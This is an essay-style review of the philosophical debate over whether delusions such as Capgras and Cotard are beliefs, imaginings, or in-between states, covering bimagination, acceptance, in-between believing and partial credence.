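# In-between attitudes proposed for delusions: bimagination, acceptance and partial belief

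## Why some delusions seem to be neither belief nor imagination

Delusions are a symptom of schizophrenia, dementia and several other conditions. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, describes them as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". They are often strange, but they need not be false. For example, a man can have a delusion of jealousy about a wife who really is unfaithful. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether delusions are beliefs, because some people with delusions assert a claim with apparent conviction and then act much as if it were false.

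Capgras delusion is the usual example. A person with this delusion says that an impostor has replaced someone close, typically a spouse or relative. Young (2014), in *Amending the revisionist model*, notes that patients acknowledge how closely the "impostor" resembles the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) describes a man who says his wife has been replaced but shows no worry about her and does not look for her. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, adds a patient who thinks her doctors and nurses are out to poison her but happily eats the food they bring, and a man who says he is to marry that evening but makes no preparations. In Cotard delusion, a person says that she is dead or that she has no body. Frankish (2014), in *Are Delusions Acceptances?*, points out that most such patients do not arrange their own funerals (one early patient did). Frankish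 doubts that anyone would guess what the delusion was if the patient kept quiet about it.

Many other delusions do lead to action, sometimes disastrously. One man thought he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it off, and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds. Some people with Cotard delusion stop eating and washing. *What are delusions?*, a review of the debate by López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro, cites a 1996 study by Young and Leafhead as showing that all Cotard patients display some behaviour in line with the delusion, so we shouldn't read too much into their failure to arrange funerals.

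The same patient may also act on a delusion in some ways and not in others. In *Delusion and Doxasticism*, Noordhof retells a 2007 case report about a man with Capgras delusion who treated the "impostor" gently and seemed pleased to see her. Yet he once left the house to search for his real wife, and he urged the impostor to go with him to the police to report the disappearance. Philosophers' one-line examples may seem neat partly because they leave out such details. So the puzzle applies only to some delusions, and perhaps only to some periods of one person's delusion.

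These cases are odd because they show circumscription, meaning that the claim a person asserts does not spread into their other beliefs, feelings and actions. Circumscription comes in degrees. Delusions on a single theme, such as Capgras and Cotard, tend to be circumscribed, while delusions with several themes, which are more common in schizophrenia, tend towards the opposite, elaboration. These are only tendencies, since a woman with Capgras delusion may go on to suspect that the man she believes is impersonating her husband plans to harm her.

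### What a belief normally does

Whether the man with Capgras delusion believes what he says depends on what belief is, and much of the debate defines belief by its functional role. The functional role of a mental state consists of its typical causes and its typical effects on inference, feeling, speech and action. López-Silva and colleagues give the example of the belief that the cat is hungry. Meowing near the feeder typically causes this belief, which in turn leads a person to conclude that the cat has not eaten for a while and to look for cat food.

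The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science picks out two features of belief on which most researchers agree: people form and revise beliefs in response to evidence, and beliefs, together with suitable desires, make people act across a range of contexts. Arguments about delusion also turn on inference, emotion and sincere assertion. Roughly, and with exceptions in every cell, the comparison looks like this:

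| Part of the role | Belief | Imagining | Circumscribed delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to evidence | The person forms and revises it on evidence | The person can imagine what she knows to be false | Resists counter-evidence, though some patients give way |
| Inference | Combines with whatever else the person believes | Conclusions stay inside the imagined scenario | Few conclusions about the rest of life |
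| Action | Guides action in most settings | Guides action in play and pretence, seldom elsewhere | Patchy or absent |
| Emotion | Fitting feelings usually follow | Feelings often follow, as when one imagines a friend's accident | Often missing or out of keeping, sometimes intense |
| Sincere assertion | The person says it and means it | The person will say that she is only imagining | Firm, even at a social cost |

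A circumscribed delusion looks like belief in the bottom row of the table but more like imagining in the rows for inference and action, so neither label fits it completely.

The rows do not carry equal weight. Resistance to evidence separates delusion from belief less well than one might think, partly because superstitious people also resist evidence and partly because some patients respond to it. Noordhof mentions a man, MF, who stopped saying that his wife was an impostor when someone pointed out his own initials engraved in her ring. Another patient, LU, said that she was dead, and slowly gave up this claim after others remarked that the dead people she had come across did not move or talk. LU's case is also a reason for caution about the emotion row, because she was tearful, very distressed and anxious to learn whether the hospital was heaven.

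Action matters more, though belief and imagining differ in degree in how they motivate it. Imagining can move people to act, as when a child pretending to be an elephant "sprays" another child through an imaginary trunk. But children who pretend that a lump of playdough is a pie are still surprised if somebody takes a real bite. Noordhof concludes that belief is the state whose role in motivating action depends least on context. By that standard, a patient who says that the nurses are poisoning her and then eats her whole meal lacks a central feature of belief.

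Doxasticism, the dominant view among psychologists and psychiatrists, holds that delusions are beliefs. Non-doxasticism denies this of some or all delusions. The functional argument for non-doxasticism is that a state is a belief only if it plays belief's role, and some delusions do not play it, so those delusions are not beliefs. A doxasticist can dispute either premise, by saying that ordinary beliefs often fall short of the full role as well or that the case reports exaggerate the shortfall. She can also say that the man with Capgras delusion has the belief, and that something else, such as fear of the psychiatric ward, keeps him from acting on it.

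Many non-doxasticists accept that some delusions are beliefs, and some doxasticists accept that some are not. Noordhof's *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism* uses the term "delusion-characterising state" for the state whose content is the delusional claim, without assuming that it is a belief or some other kind of state. What kind of state it is could affect treatment. If it is a belief, López-Silva and colleagues observe, it may make sense to go through the arguments for and against it with the patient. If it is more like a perceptual illusion, argument is unlikely to help.

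### Currie's proposal and its main difficulty

Circumscribed delusions resemble imaginings in how little they affect the rest of a person's life, but they are hard to classify as imaginings because people assert them. Someone who merely imagines that her husband is an impostor does not take him to be one, and she does not tell her doctor that he is.

Currie (2000), in *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations*, answered this by proposing that people with delusions mistake their imaginings for beliefs. He started from the psychologist Chris Frith's claim that a loss of the sense of agency, roughly the sense of being the author of one's own thoughts and movements, is central to schizophrenia. If a woman imagines that an impostor has replaced her husband, and doesn't notice that she is producing the thought herself, it will seem to her to come from the world, and she will take it for a belief.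 Currie treated hallucinations similarly, as imaginings that the person mistakes for perceptions.

On this account, the woman imagines the claim and also believes that she believes it. The imagining explains why her delusion is circumscribed. When people imagine something that conflicts with their beliefs, they push those beliefs into the background without giving them up, and nobody expects them to rearrange their lives around what they imagine. Her belief that she believes the claim explains why she asserts it sincerely.

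But that second state brings the original puzzle back. A man who believes that he believes an impostor has replaced his wife will, if he consults his own opinion, conclude that there is an impostor. He ought then to worry about his wife or wonder what the impostor wants. Currie himself noted that such a person would probably assume the claim to be true and so come to believe it. Noordhof thinks the two states are more closely connected, because believing that one believes a claim already includes much of the functional role of believing it, including readiness to act on it. Treating the belief about one's own mind as unconscious could avoid this problem, but then the proposal would no longer explain why patients report believing the claim.

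The philosopher Neil Levy makes the same point in a blog post, *Imagination and delusion*. He argues that taking oneself to believe something seems to be enough to believe it. He grants that there are apparent exceptions, such as self-deception, but says Currie needs to explain why delusion should be another. Levy also thinks that imaginings tend to turn into beliefs even when people start out knowing that they are imagining. His most striking example is Paul Ingram, whose daughters accused him of abuse. Ingram at first denied it, then tried on his pastor's advice to imagine the events in order to "recover" the memories, and eventually confessed even to taking part in Satanic sacrifices. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it makes it harder to see why a patient who has lost track of the fact that she is imagining something would not come to believe it.

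Philip Gerrans, who defends a view related to Currie's, replied to Levy that patients cannot sustain the kind of thinking that would test the delusional thought against everything else they know. He added that people act on imagination all the time. A parent whose teenager is late home phones friends, paces and drives around the suburb without really believing that anything terrible has happened. This second reply helps to explain delusions that people act on, but if imagination moves people that readily, calling a delusion an imagining no longer explains why the man with Capgras delusion stays at home. Noordhof raises a further worry, taken from Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, that a person who mistakes imaginings for beliefs might be expected to do so generally, whereas people with a single-theme delusion make the mistake about one subject.

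### Four meanings of "in-between"

If some delusions are not quite beliefs, and calling them imagination replaces one puzzle with another, they may be something in between. At least four different ideas fit that description.

In 2009, Andy Egan proposed a new kind of attitude, bimagination, whose functional role combines parts of the roles of belief and imagination. On this view, the man with Capgras delusion is in a definite mental state, but everyday psychology has no word for it.

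Keith Frankish relies on acceptance, an attitude that philosophers had already described for other purposes. To accept a claim in this sense is to commit oneself to using it as a premise in conscious reasoning and decision, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Frankish thinks that acceptance is closely tied to language, which would explain why delusions show most clearly in what patients say and how they argue. The cautious version of his view is that whatever is belief-like in a delusion is acceptance. He calls this "a fairly weak claim" because he holds that all conscious belief is also a form of acceptance. Currie's view also uses an existing attitude, but adds that the patient is mistaken about it.

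Schwitzgebel posits no extra attitude and instead treats "believes" as a vague word, like "tall". If a man is five feet eleven, it may be best just to give his height, without saying that he is tall or denying it. Likewise, when enough of belief's role is missing, it is not quite right to say either that a patient believes the nurses are poisoning her or that she fails to believe it. It is better to describe what she says, does and feels. As López-Silva and colleagues put it, the ascription of belief is what lies in between on this view, and the patient is not in a third kind of state.

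The remaining idea is that the patient is only moderately confident, which is probably how most people would understand "she half-believes it". Philosophers measure confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the result a credence, or partial belief. Someone unsure whether she locked the door might have a credence of 0.5 that she did. None of Egan, Frankish and Schwitzgebel offers this as an account of circumscribed delusions, and it would fit the poisoning case badly. A patient who thought there was even a one-in-ten chance that her dinner was poisoned would presumably not eat it, and she would hardly state as fact that the nurses had poisoned it. Conviction does rise and fall over the course of some delusions, so degrees of confidence may help explain how a delusion changes from month to month. They do not explain how a patient can say with certainty that her food is poisoned and still eat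 it calmly.

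## Schwitzgebel's in-between believing and how it differs from partial confidence, 2001 to 2010

Schwitzgebel developed his account of belief by considering ordinary people before he applied it to delusions. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), he argued that people are often in between believing a claim and failing to believe it. He doubted that philosophers could describe such people properly by treating belief as a degree of confidence or as a representation in the mind. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom retells the paper's three main examples before criticising them in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* (2007).

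Konstantin lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel in his first year at university. At the time, Schwitzgebel had a full belief about what Konstantin's surname was. At eighty he will have no memory of Konstantin. At times in between, he will recall the surname in some circumstances but not in others, and it seems odd to suppose that the belief disappears at one particular moment.

Roshini teaches fourth grade. She always lists the low prime numbers correctly, leaving out 1. But she sometimes defines a prime as a positive whole number that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself, which would include 1. She would usually agree to this definition readily, though she would correct it if someone pressed her.

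Antonio's case is about religion. In some moods he feels sure that a benevolent God guides the universe, and in others he thinks talk of God is a beautiful metaphor or nonsense. He is certain that God is involved when a child is born, but the idea seems foolish to him when the church gossips are at his house. Most of the time he is eating breakfast or mowing the lawn and not thinking about God. Even then, he would marvel at creation if a robin flew past and turn atheist if one of the gossips dropped by.

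### Matching a stereotype

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) set out the theory behind these verdicts. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions that people associate with a trait or state of mind. The stereotype for being hot-tempered, for example, includes responding angrily to minor provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. Schwitzgebel thinks that to be hot-tempered is just to match this stereotype, and that to believe something is just to match the stereotype for that belief well enough.

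His main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with it are behavioural, such as saying that there is beer in the fridge, or going there when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, meaning tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised if one opens the fridge and finds no beer. Others are cognitive, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house.

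Earlier philosophers who explained belief by dispositions mostly left out conscious experience, because they hoped to replace talk about minds with talk about behaviour. This left them open to counterexamples like Hilary Putnam's "super-spartans", who feel pain but don't show it in most of the usual ways. Schwitzgebel doesn't share that hope, so his account can include what the super-spartans feel as well as what they do.

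No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having a belief. Even a feeling of inner assent to a sentence isn't enough, since a person may misunderstand the sentence or be deceiving herself. Roughly, the more of the stereotype for a belief a person matches, and the more central the matching parts are, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief. How close the match must be depends on the purpose of the conversation. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who doesn't know whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or American natives. Saying that she believes this is fine if the question is how she will do in a quiz on dates, but misleading if the question is whether she realises that Europeans landed there. Only the best short description of her state of mind changes between the two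 cases, not the state itself.

People also fail to show a disposition for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest or even admit to having it. His stinginess is an excusing condition, a circumstance that explains why someone who has a belief doesn't show the disposition. If speaking would set off a bomb, Joe's silence would not count against his belief at all. Other conditions excuse only in part. If Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't realise Budweiser is a beer, it is hard to say whether he believes there is beer in it.

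Excuses need a limit, because otherwise one could defend any claim about what a person believes by excusing every failure to act on it. Schwitzgebel considers limiting them to failures that occur only in narrow circumstances. For example, if a gunman is keeping Joe quiet about his beer, Joe will talk about it again once the gunman leaves. But Schwitzgebel thinks this only spells out what people already mean by "all else being equal", and he doubts that anyone will find a precise rule. He relies on practised judgement about how widely the pattern would break down and how much that matters. This is a weakness of the account, because hard cases are often the ones where people disagree about what counts as an excuse.

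### No further fact

Because people can match a stereotype in part, the account allows for cases between believing and not believing. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her friends and defends him when her husband worries. Yet she is afraid and suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and in certain moods she would tell her therapist that she thinks he smokes.

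Schwitzgebel thinks that someone could know everything about Geraldine's mind and still be unable to classify her as believing or not believing that her son smokes. If believing is nothing more than matching the stereotype, then once we have listed all the ways in which she matches it and fails to match it, there are, in his words, "no further facts to report" about whether she really believes it.

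This argument depends on dispositionalism, the view that believing consists in having the right dispositions, but the vagueness of belief depends on it less. Schwitzgebel pointed out in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) that other leading theories also allow for in-between cases. If a belief is a state with a certain functional role, for instance, a state can fill only part of that role. A philosopher can therefore accept that Geraldine is in between without accepting that her belief consists only of her dispositions.

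Schwitzgebel recommends his account as a useful way to think about belief and does not claim to have discovered what belief is in some deeper sense. He sees no point in asking which account is "really" true, a question he compares to insisting that the ace is the highest card whatever the game.

### Juliet, who argues for equality and reacts otherwise

The best-known case in the 2010 paper is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and argues for it sincerely. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white or Asian one. Her bias affects her grading, and she expects less wit from a black cashier. She may know this about herself and try to correct it, without much success.

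Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are intellectually equal. A simple answer can still be good enough for a particular purpose. If someone wants to know which side she will take in a debate, one can say that she believes in equality. A black student advising another about whether to take her class can fairly say that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. A careful general description has to include how she reasons and how she reacts.

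Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet simply believes in equality, because belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls Juliet's automatic and habitual responses "alief". Schwitzgebel thinks this makes the division too sharp, since habits respond to evidence too. When he starts parking in a new lot, for example, he soon heads towards it without thinking. But Juliet's considered judgement may owe much to her liberal politics and might change very slowly if the evidence turned against it.

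David Hunter takes the opposite view, that a person can believe a claim she rejects as false. Schwitzgebel says he would lean this way if he had to choose, because Juliet's daily behaviour matters most to her students and colleagues. But Hunter's view leaves out her best assessment of the evidence, which also seems to be part of what she believes.

One could also ascribe both beliefs to Juliet, which is how Schwitzgebel reads Brie Gertler. (Frankish has a related reading, on which what people avow and what they do can reflect beliefs of two different kinds.) Schwitzgebel objects that "she believes both" only confuses matters until one explains in which respects Juliet acts as an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. After that, he sees no use in adding that she has two contradictory beliefs. He also thinks, as a practical matter, that if philosophers let a sincere judgement settle what someone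 believes, they would play down the fact that people can be completely persuaded of something and still not live accordingly.

### Why not a degree of confidence?

In 2002, Schwitzgebel rejected the idea that Geraldine and Juliet are just unsure. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that her son smokes would be hesitant about it most of the time, but Geraldine is quite confident in some situations that he doesn't smoke and ready in others to say that he does. This is unlike ordinary uncertainty about an election or the toss of a die.

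Schwitzgebel accepts that people have degrees of confidence, and he lists low confidence as one of several common ways of departing from a belief's stereotype, along with self-deception, partial forgetting and failing to draw an obvious conclusion. If Joe is only fairly sure that he has beer, he will say "let me check" when his guest asks for one, and he will be less surprised to find none. A single number can describe Joe well because all his dispositions weaken for the same reason. In most of the other patterns, some dispositions stay at full strength while others are missing.

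To take an invented example, suppose that the stereotype for believing that the library closes at five on Fridays consists of ten dispositions. Five concern speech and deliberate thought. A believer says that it closes at five when someone asks, corrects a friend who says six, thinks "it closes at five" when the subject comes up, concludes that a Friday evening meeting needs another room, and will bet on the closing time. The other five concern habit and feeling. She returns her books before five on Fridays, hurries if she is running late, packs up as five approaches, borrows what she needs for the evening before the library closes, and is surprised if she sees people going in at six.

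Give each disposition a strength between 0 and 1. Nora is unsure when the library closes, with a credence of 0.5, and has all ten dispositions at half strength. Her total is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Vera has the five dispositions of speech and thought in full and lacks the other five, with no excusing condition to explain it. Her total is (5 × 1) + (5 × 0) = 5. The totals match, but one would expect the two women to behave quite differently:

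| Situation | Nora: ten dispositions at half strength | Vera: five in full, five missing |
|---|---|---|
| A friend asks when the library closes on Fridays | "Five, maybe. I'd check." | "Five." |
| Someone sells a ticket that pays £10 if it closes at five | Pays up to £5, which is a bet at even odds | Pays almost £10 |
| She has a book to return on a Friday | Looks up the hours, or sometimes goes early | Strolls over at half past five |
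| She sees people going in at six | Is mildly surprised | Is not surprised at all |
| She reads a sign giving the closing time as five | Becomes sure, and all ten dispositions get stronger | Agrees with the sign and carries on as before |

The best single number for describing each woman is 0.5, the average strength of her dispositions. It is exactly right for each of Nora's dispositions but off by 0.5 for each of Vera's, which are all either 0 or 1. The difference is clearest in the last row, where the sign removes Nora's doubt and so changes everything that depended on it, whereas Vera had no doubt to begin with.

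The example is much tidier than real life. Dispositions don't always weaken in proportion to credence. For example, a person who thinks a bridge has an even chance of collapsing stays off it altogether. Schwitzgebel also wouldn't measure belief by a plain sum, because he thinks that some dispositions count for more than others and that the list could go on indefinitely. Rowbottom asks how, in that case, anyone could measure what proportion of a stereotype a person matches. Schwitzgebel's answer is in effect that people have to judge it roughly, as they do when they call someone hot-tempered.

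Rowbottom also imagines a prankster who is sure that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. The prankster skates warily and pictures disasters, but he warns nobody because he would love to see someone fall through. He plainly believes that the ice is thin, yet he lacks many of the dispositions that usually go with that belief. This would be a serious problem for an account that only counted dispositions. Schwitzgebel can say that the prankster's malice is an excusing condition, and Rowbottom accepts that excusing conditions partly deal with the case.

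### Rowbottom's shifting credences

Rowbottom's main reply is that a person's credence in a claim can change with context, because it depends on what else she takes to be true at the time. He writes D(p, B) for a person's degree of belief in a claim p given background information B. She can consistently have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B1) = 1, where B1 is different background information. Rowbottom suggests that in-between believing might just be having a credence that is highly sensitive to context.

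Rowbottom doesn't think the 2001 cases force anyone to say more than this. In the Konstantin case, he points out, Schwitzgebel might have failed to recall the name even in his first year if he had been blind drunk. If recalling something only in some contexts made a belief in-between, every belief would be in-between. Rowbottom thinks Roshini simply has inconsistent beliefs, as brilliant people sometimes do. Schwitzgebel mostly describes Antonio's feelings, which Rowbottom considers a poor guide to confidence. He cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who observed in 1926 that people don't feel strongly about things they take for granted. Ramsey proposed measuring a person's confidence by the bets they would accept. If Antonio's bets on God's existence changed with his mood, that would show his credence was unstable, and Rowbottom sees no need for a further kind of state.

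Schwitzgebel made two objections to this in 2010. First, he asked what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. People keep their beliefs when they fall asleep or turn to other topics, so an account of Juliet should describe her overall attitude, which a list of shifting credences doesn't do. Second, he argued that Juliet can show her egalitarian and biased sides at once. While grading a black student's essay that defends intellectual equality, she might undervalue the essay yet sincerely agree with its conclusion.

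Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, answered both objections and worked out the proposal in more detail. He used another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Kaipeng, a Stoic who sincerely judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. If Kaipeng's credence that death is bad is 0.1 when he thinks he is safe and 0.9 when he thinks death is imminent, then it is low in the barracks and rises when he learns on the battlefield that death is imminent. This would explain why he trembles, though he may not be rational. Rowbottom adds that a mood or emotion can change a credence directly, without any new information. Antonio might be a believer when full of wonder, an agnostic when calm and an unbeliever when irritated.

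Rowbottom replies to the question about the lawn that Juliet's credence may stay the same while she mows, washes the dishes and sleeps, and change only when something triggers it, such as meeting someone who isn't white. This seems right, and it answers the objection. He has more trouble with the essay. He suggests that Juliet may be wrong about how confident she is, since people can't always tell by introspection, or that her credence may fluctuate too quickly for anyone to notice.

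Rowbottom could say that Vera's credence in the library closing at five is 1 when she is talking about the library and 0 when she is on her way there. These two values would fit all of her behaviour. A friend could test this by walking with her at half past five on a Friday and asking when the library closes. If her credence has dropped to 0, she should say that it closes later than five. If she says "five" and keeps walking with her book, no single credence at that moment seems to explain both her answer and her walk.

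Rowbottom might reply that Vera's answer doesn't reflect her real credence, or that her credence jumps up when she hears the question and drops back after she has answered. Both are possible. But if a credence can change with every question and every step, one can fit any pattern of behaviour by choosing a suitable number for each disposition. Giving Vera ten credences for ten dispositions would only restate her dispositional profile in numbers. The shifting view is informative only if it comes with an account, given in advance, of what makes a credence shift. Such an account works quite well for Antonio, whose words and feelings change together with his mood. It works less well for Juliet, at least if she can agree with an essay and undervalue it at the same moment. Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in such cases, and he allows that different people may need different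 explanations.

### Do stored representations explain more?

In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object to the idea that belief consists in dispositions. They defend representationalism, the view that a person believes something by having a mental representation with that content. They think that people literally store such representations, much as computers store data. On their view, a list of Juliet's dispositions describes how she behaves, and her stored representations explain why.

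They think the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. On their view, Juliet has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one, in different fragments. She draws on the egalitarian belief when she plans and speaks, while her spontaneous reactions draw on the racist one. In the case of the forgotten surname, they ask whether Schwitzgebel still has the representation stored and how easily he can retrieve it. Psychologists could investigate this by testing when he can recall the name and when he can only recognise it. They say that if the original story gives no clear answer, that is because it leaves out the relevant details.

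Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, among other evidence, an old card-sorting experiment. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although the cards are the same. A representationalist can explain the difference by the extra work of handling negations, since the second group has to translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart". A dispositionalist could say that believing the second instruction includes a disposition to sort slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reasonably ask where that disposition comes from.

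They make a similar argument about causes. A glass doesn't break simply because it is fragile; something has to hit it, and the structure of the glass explains why the blow breaks it. If a belief is a disposition, something must likewise trigger it and something must underlie it. They doubt that beliefs correspond to tidy kinds of brain state, so they expect the underlying structures to be mental representations. But if representations do all the causing, little of dispositionalism seems to remain.

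Schwitzgebel had answered an earlier form of this objection in a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, after Mandelbaum and Ned Block invited him to their seminar at New York University. He accepts that the mind uses representations and that people might get the dispositions of a believer by having the right ones, but he doesn't want to build a particular theory of how the mind works into the definition of belief. For example, he believes that his daughter is at school, that she is at JFK Elementary, that Kate is at JFK Elementary and that Kate is in Ms. Salinas' class. It isn't clear whether he stores each of these separately or stores one and derives the others, or which one he would store. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, adds that representationalists have to say exactly which of these many similar representations is used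 in any given inference or action.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments can answer these questions. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should usually confirm it faster than the fact that there are fewer than 127, which she has to work out. They admit that timing isn't a perfect guide, because retrieving an old password can take longer than making an easy inference.

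In the blog post, Schwitzgebel also says that philosophers want an account of belief in order to predict and explain behaviour and experience. He imagines aliens whose behaviour and experience are virtually identical to those of humans but whose minds have a very different internal structure. If belief required the human structure, the aliens would have no beliefs, however much they seemed to. Given what philosophers want the account for, he thinks it better to say that the aliens do have beliefs.

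The card-sorting result is good evidence that representations explain some of what people do. A dispositionalist can accept that, and it doesn't settle what Juliet believes. Even if psychologists found a racist and an egalitarian representation in her mind, Schwitzgebel would deny that she fully believes both. He pointed out in 2010 that the early stages of vision contain representations that nobody would call beliefs. On the main representationalist theories, a representation has to connect with the rest of a person's thinking to count as a belief. If each of Juliet's representations connects only partly, she is in between believing and not believing on those theories too.

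Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would still say she has both beliefs. They concede that their theory often conflicts with everyday judgements about what people believe, but they think the science should take precedence. Schwitzgebel has said he would give up dispositionalism if cognitive science found one particular structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

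## Egan's bimagination, 2009

In "Imagination, Delusion, and Self-Deception", a chapter in a 2009 collection, Andy Egan argued that a particular mental state lies behind the dispositions of a man with Capgras delusion, whereas Schwitzgebel would only describe those dispositions.

Egan looks at two ways of avoiding the conclusion that patients believe such peculiar things. One is to say that the patient believes something less peculiar. Perhaps the man believes only that it is as if an impostor had replaced his wife, which may be a fair report of how she seems to him. The other is to say that the patient has some attitude other than belief toward the original claim, as Currie did when he said that the man imagines it. Egan takes the second approach, but he thinks delusions fit imagining about as badly as they fit belief, so he proposes bimagination.

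### The argument from mixed roles

Egan's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A mental state counts as a belief, an imagining or some other attitude because of its functional role.
2. The state behind a circumscribed delusion has part of belief's role and part of imagining's role.
3. The parts of a role can come apart, so a state can have some of them without the others.
4. A state with a mixed role is therefore possible, and it fits the patient better than a belief or an imagining does.

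The claim that delusions have a mixed role depends on the case reports. Delusions spread less through a person's thinking, and give way to evidence less readily, than one would expect of typical beliefs. But they spread more than one would expect of typical imaginings. Sinhababu points out in *Imagination and Belief* that Egan takes account of patients who attack the supposed impostor, and people rarely attack someone over something they are only imagining.

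One can accept all this and still call delusions beliefs. Bayne (2011) reports in *Delusions as Doxastic States* that the philosopher Marga Reimer thinks the functional-role argument against calling delusions beliefs rests on a fallacy. She grants that delusions function unusually but holds that an unusual belief is still a belief. Egan needs delusions to depart far from the role of belief, and he needs imagining to explain the part of that role they lack.

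Egan argues at length against what he calls the "all-or-nothing-roles view", on which a state has either the whole of belief's role or none of it. He sees no reason why a state couldn't arise as imaginings do and then guide behaviour as beliefs do. It might also guide behaviour like a belief in some settings and like an imagining in others.

Egan illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis thought his beliefs had broken into fragments that were active in different situations, so he never used all three at once. Each belief guided him only on some occasions.

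Lewis's example shows that a belief can lack part of its usual role, but not that the missing part can come from imagining. A doxasticist could use fragments alone and say that the man with Capgras delusion has an ordinary belief in an impostor, stored in a fragment that he uses mainly when he talks about his wife. This would face the difficulty that Juliet raised for shifting credences, since some patients seem to assert the claim and fail to react to it at the same moment. But this proposal is simpler than Egan's, and Lewis's example supports it at least as well.

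Currie relied on the fact that imagining something can coexist with believing the opposite. Sinhababu can imagine that he is Spider-Man and believe that Spider-Man doesn't exist, without concluding that he himself doesn't exist. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who developed an influential theory of pretence, call this separation "cognitive quarantine" and explain it by supposing that the mind keeps beliefs and imaginings in separate "boxes". A patient who says that his wife is an impostor but goes on living with her as before seems to quarantine his delusion in a similar way.

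Egan's account lets attitudes mix freely, but he says mixtures are rare because they are "pretty maladaptive". A person who acted on her daydreams, or whose beliefs had no effect on what she did, would presumably cope badly, so it makes sense to look for such states in people whose minds are not working normally.

### Fred and the missing Wilma

Sinhababu discusses Egan's view using a 2007 case report about Fred, a 59-year-old man whose gentle treatment of his wife's "double" came up earlier. About fifteen months after his illness began, Fred came home and asked his wife, Wilma, where Wilma was. Surprised, she told him she was right there. He firmly denied it and said Wilma had probably gone out and would come back later. The table compares Fred's behavior with what one would expect of a typical believer and of someone who was only imagining.

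| Part of the role | If Fred believed that a double had replaced Wilma | If Fred only imagined it | What Fred did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Her answer would count against the belief and might end it | He would know all along that she was Wilma, so he would have nothing to dispute | Heard her answer and rejected it |
| Inference | He would conclude that Wilma was elsewhere, and wonder who this woman was | Any conclusions would stay inside the imagined story | Concluded that Wilma had probably gone out |
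| Action | He would look for Wilma and be wary of the stranger | He would do nothing, except perhaps in a game | Once went to look for Wilma and urged the double to go to the police with him, but treated the double gently |
| Emotion | He would worry about Wilma and distrust the stranger | He might feel a shiver that soon passed | Seemed pleased to see the double |
| Assertion | He would say it and mean it | He would say that he was imagining it | Told his wife firmly that she was not Wilma |

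Fred's assertion is what one would expect of a believer, but his pleasure at seeing the double is surprising if he believes it, and his actions are evidence both for and against belief. Even his resistance to evidence is hard to classify. People can go on imagining things whatever the evidence, but they have no need to argue about it, whereas Fred contradicted his wife.

Fred's case doesn't clearly support Egan's proposal. If Fred thought that Wilma had just gone out, he had no reason to worry about her that day, and his calm would be normal even if he fully believed in the double. It would still be odd that he was so friendly to a woman he took for someone else. Fred's state may also have changed from day to day. He might have believed in the double on the day he wanted to go to the police, and on other days had only a strange thought that he didn't take seriously. Egan proposes that one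 mixed state produces the whole pattern. To distinguish this from switching between two ordinary states, one would need to know what Fred said, did and felt on the same occasion.

### One definite state, and no mistake about it

Unlike Currie's view, Egan's doesn't require people with delusions to be mistaken about their own minds, because a bimagining can itself incline a person to assert the claim. Fred can sincerely tell his wife that she isn't Wilma without having any opinion about which kind of mental state he is in. Most sincere assertion works this way, as when someone says that it is raining without having thought about her own beliefs.

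Egan and Schwitzgebel would both deny that Fred's state is a clear case of belief, but Egan does not think the state is vague. In his view, it is as fully a bimagining as a typical belief is a belief. Noordhof asks how someone who half-believes something would behave, and how far that behaviour would differ from that of someone who bimagines it.

In Fred's case alone, bimagining may not differ from in-between believing at all. But in-between believing covers many patterns that have nothing to do with imagining. When Schwitzgebel could recall Konstantin's surname only in some circumstances, he wasn't partly imagining that it was Konstantin's surname. So everyone who bimagines a claim may be in between believing and not believing it, but many people who are in between don't bimagine anything. Because Egan posits one kind of state, he is also committed to expecting that the same parts of belief's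 role should tend to be missing together in different patients, whereas Schwitzgebel could accept any combination.

### Self-deception as part belief and part desire

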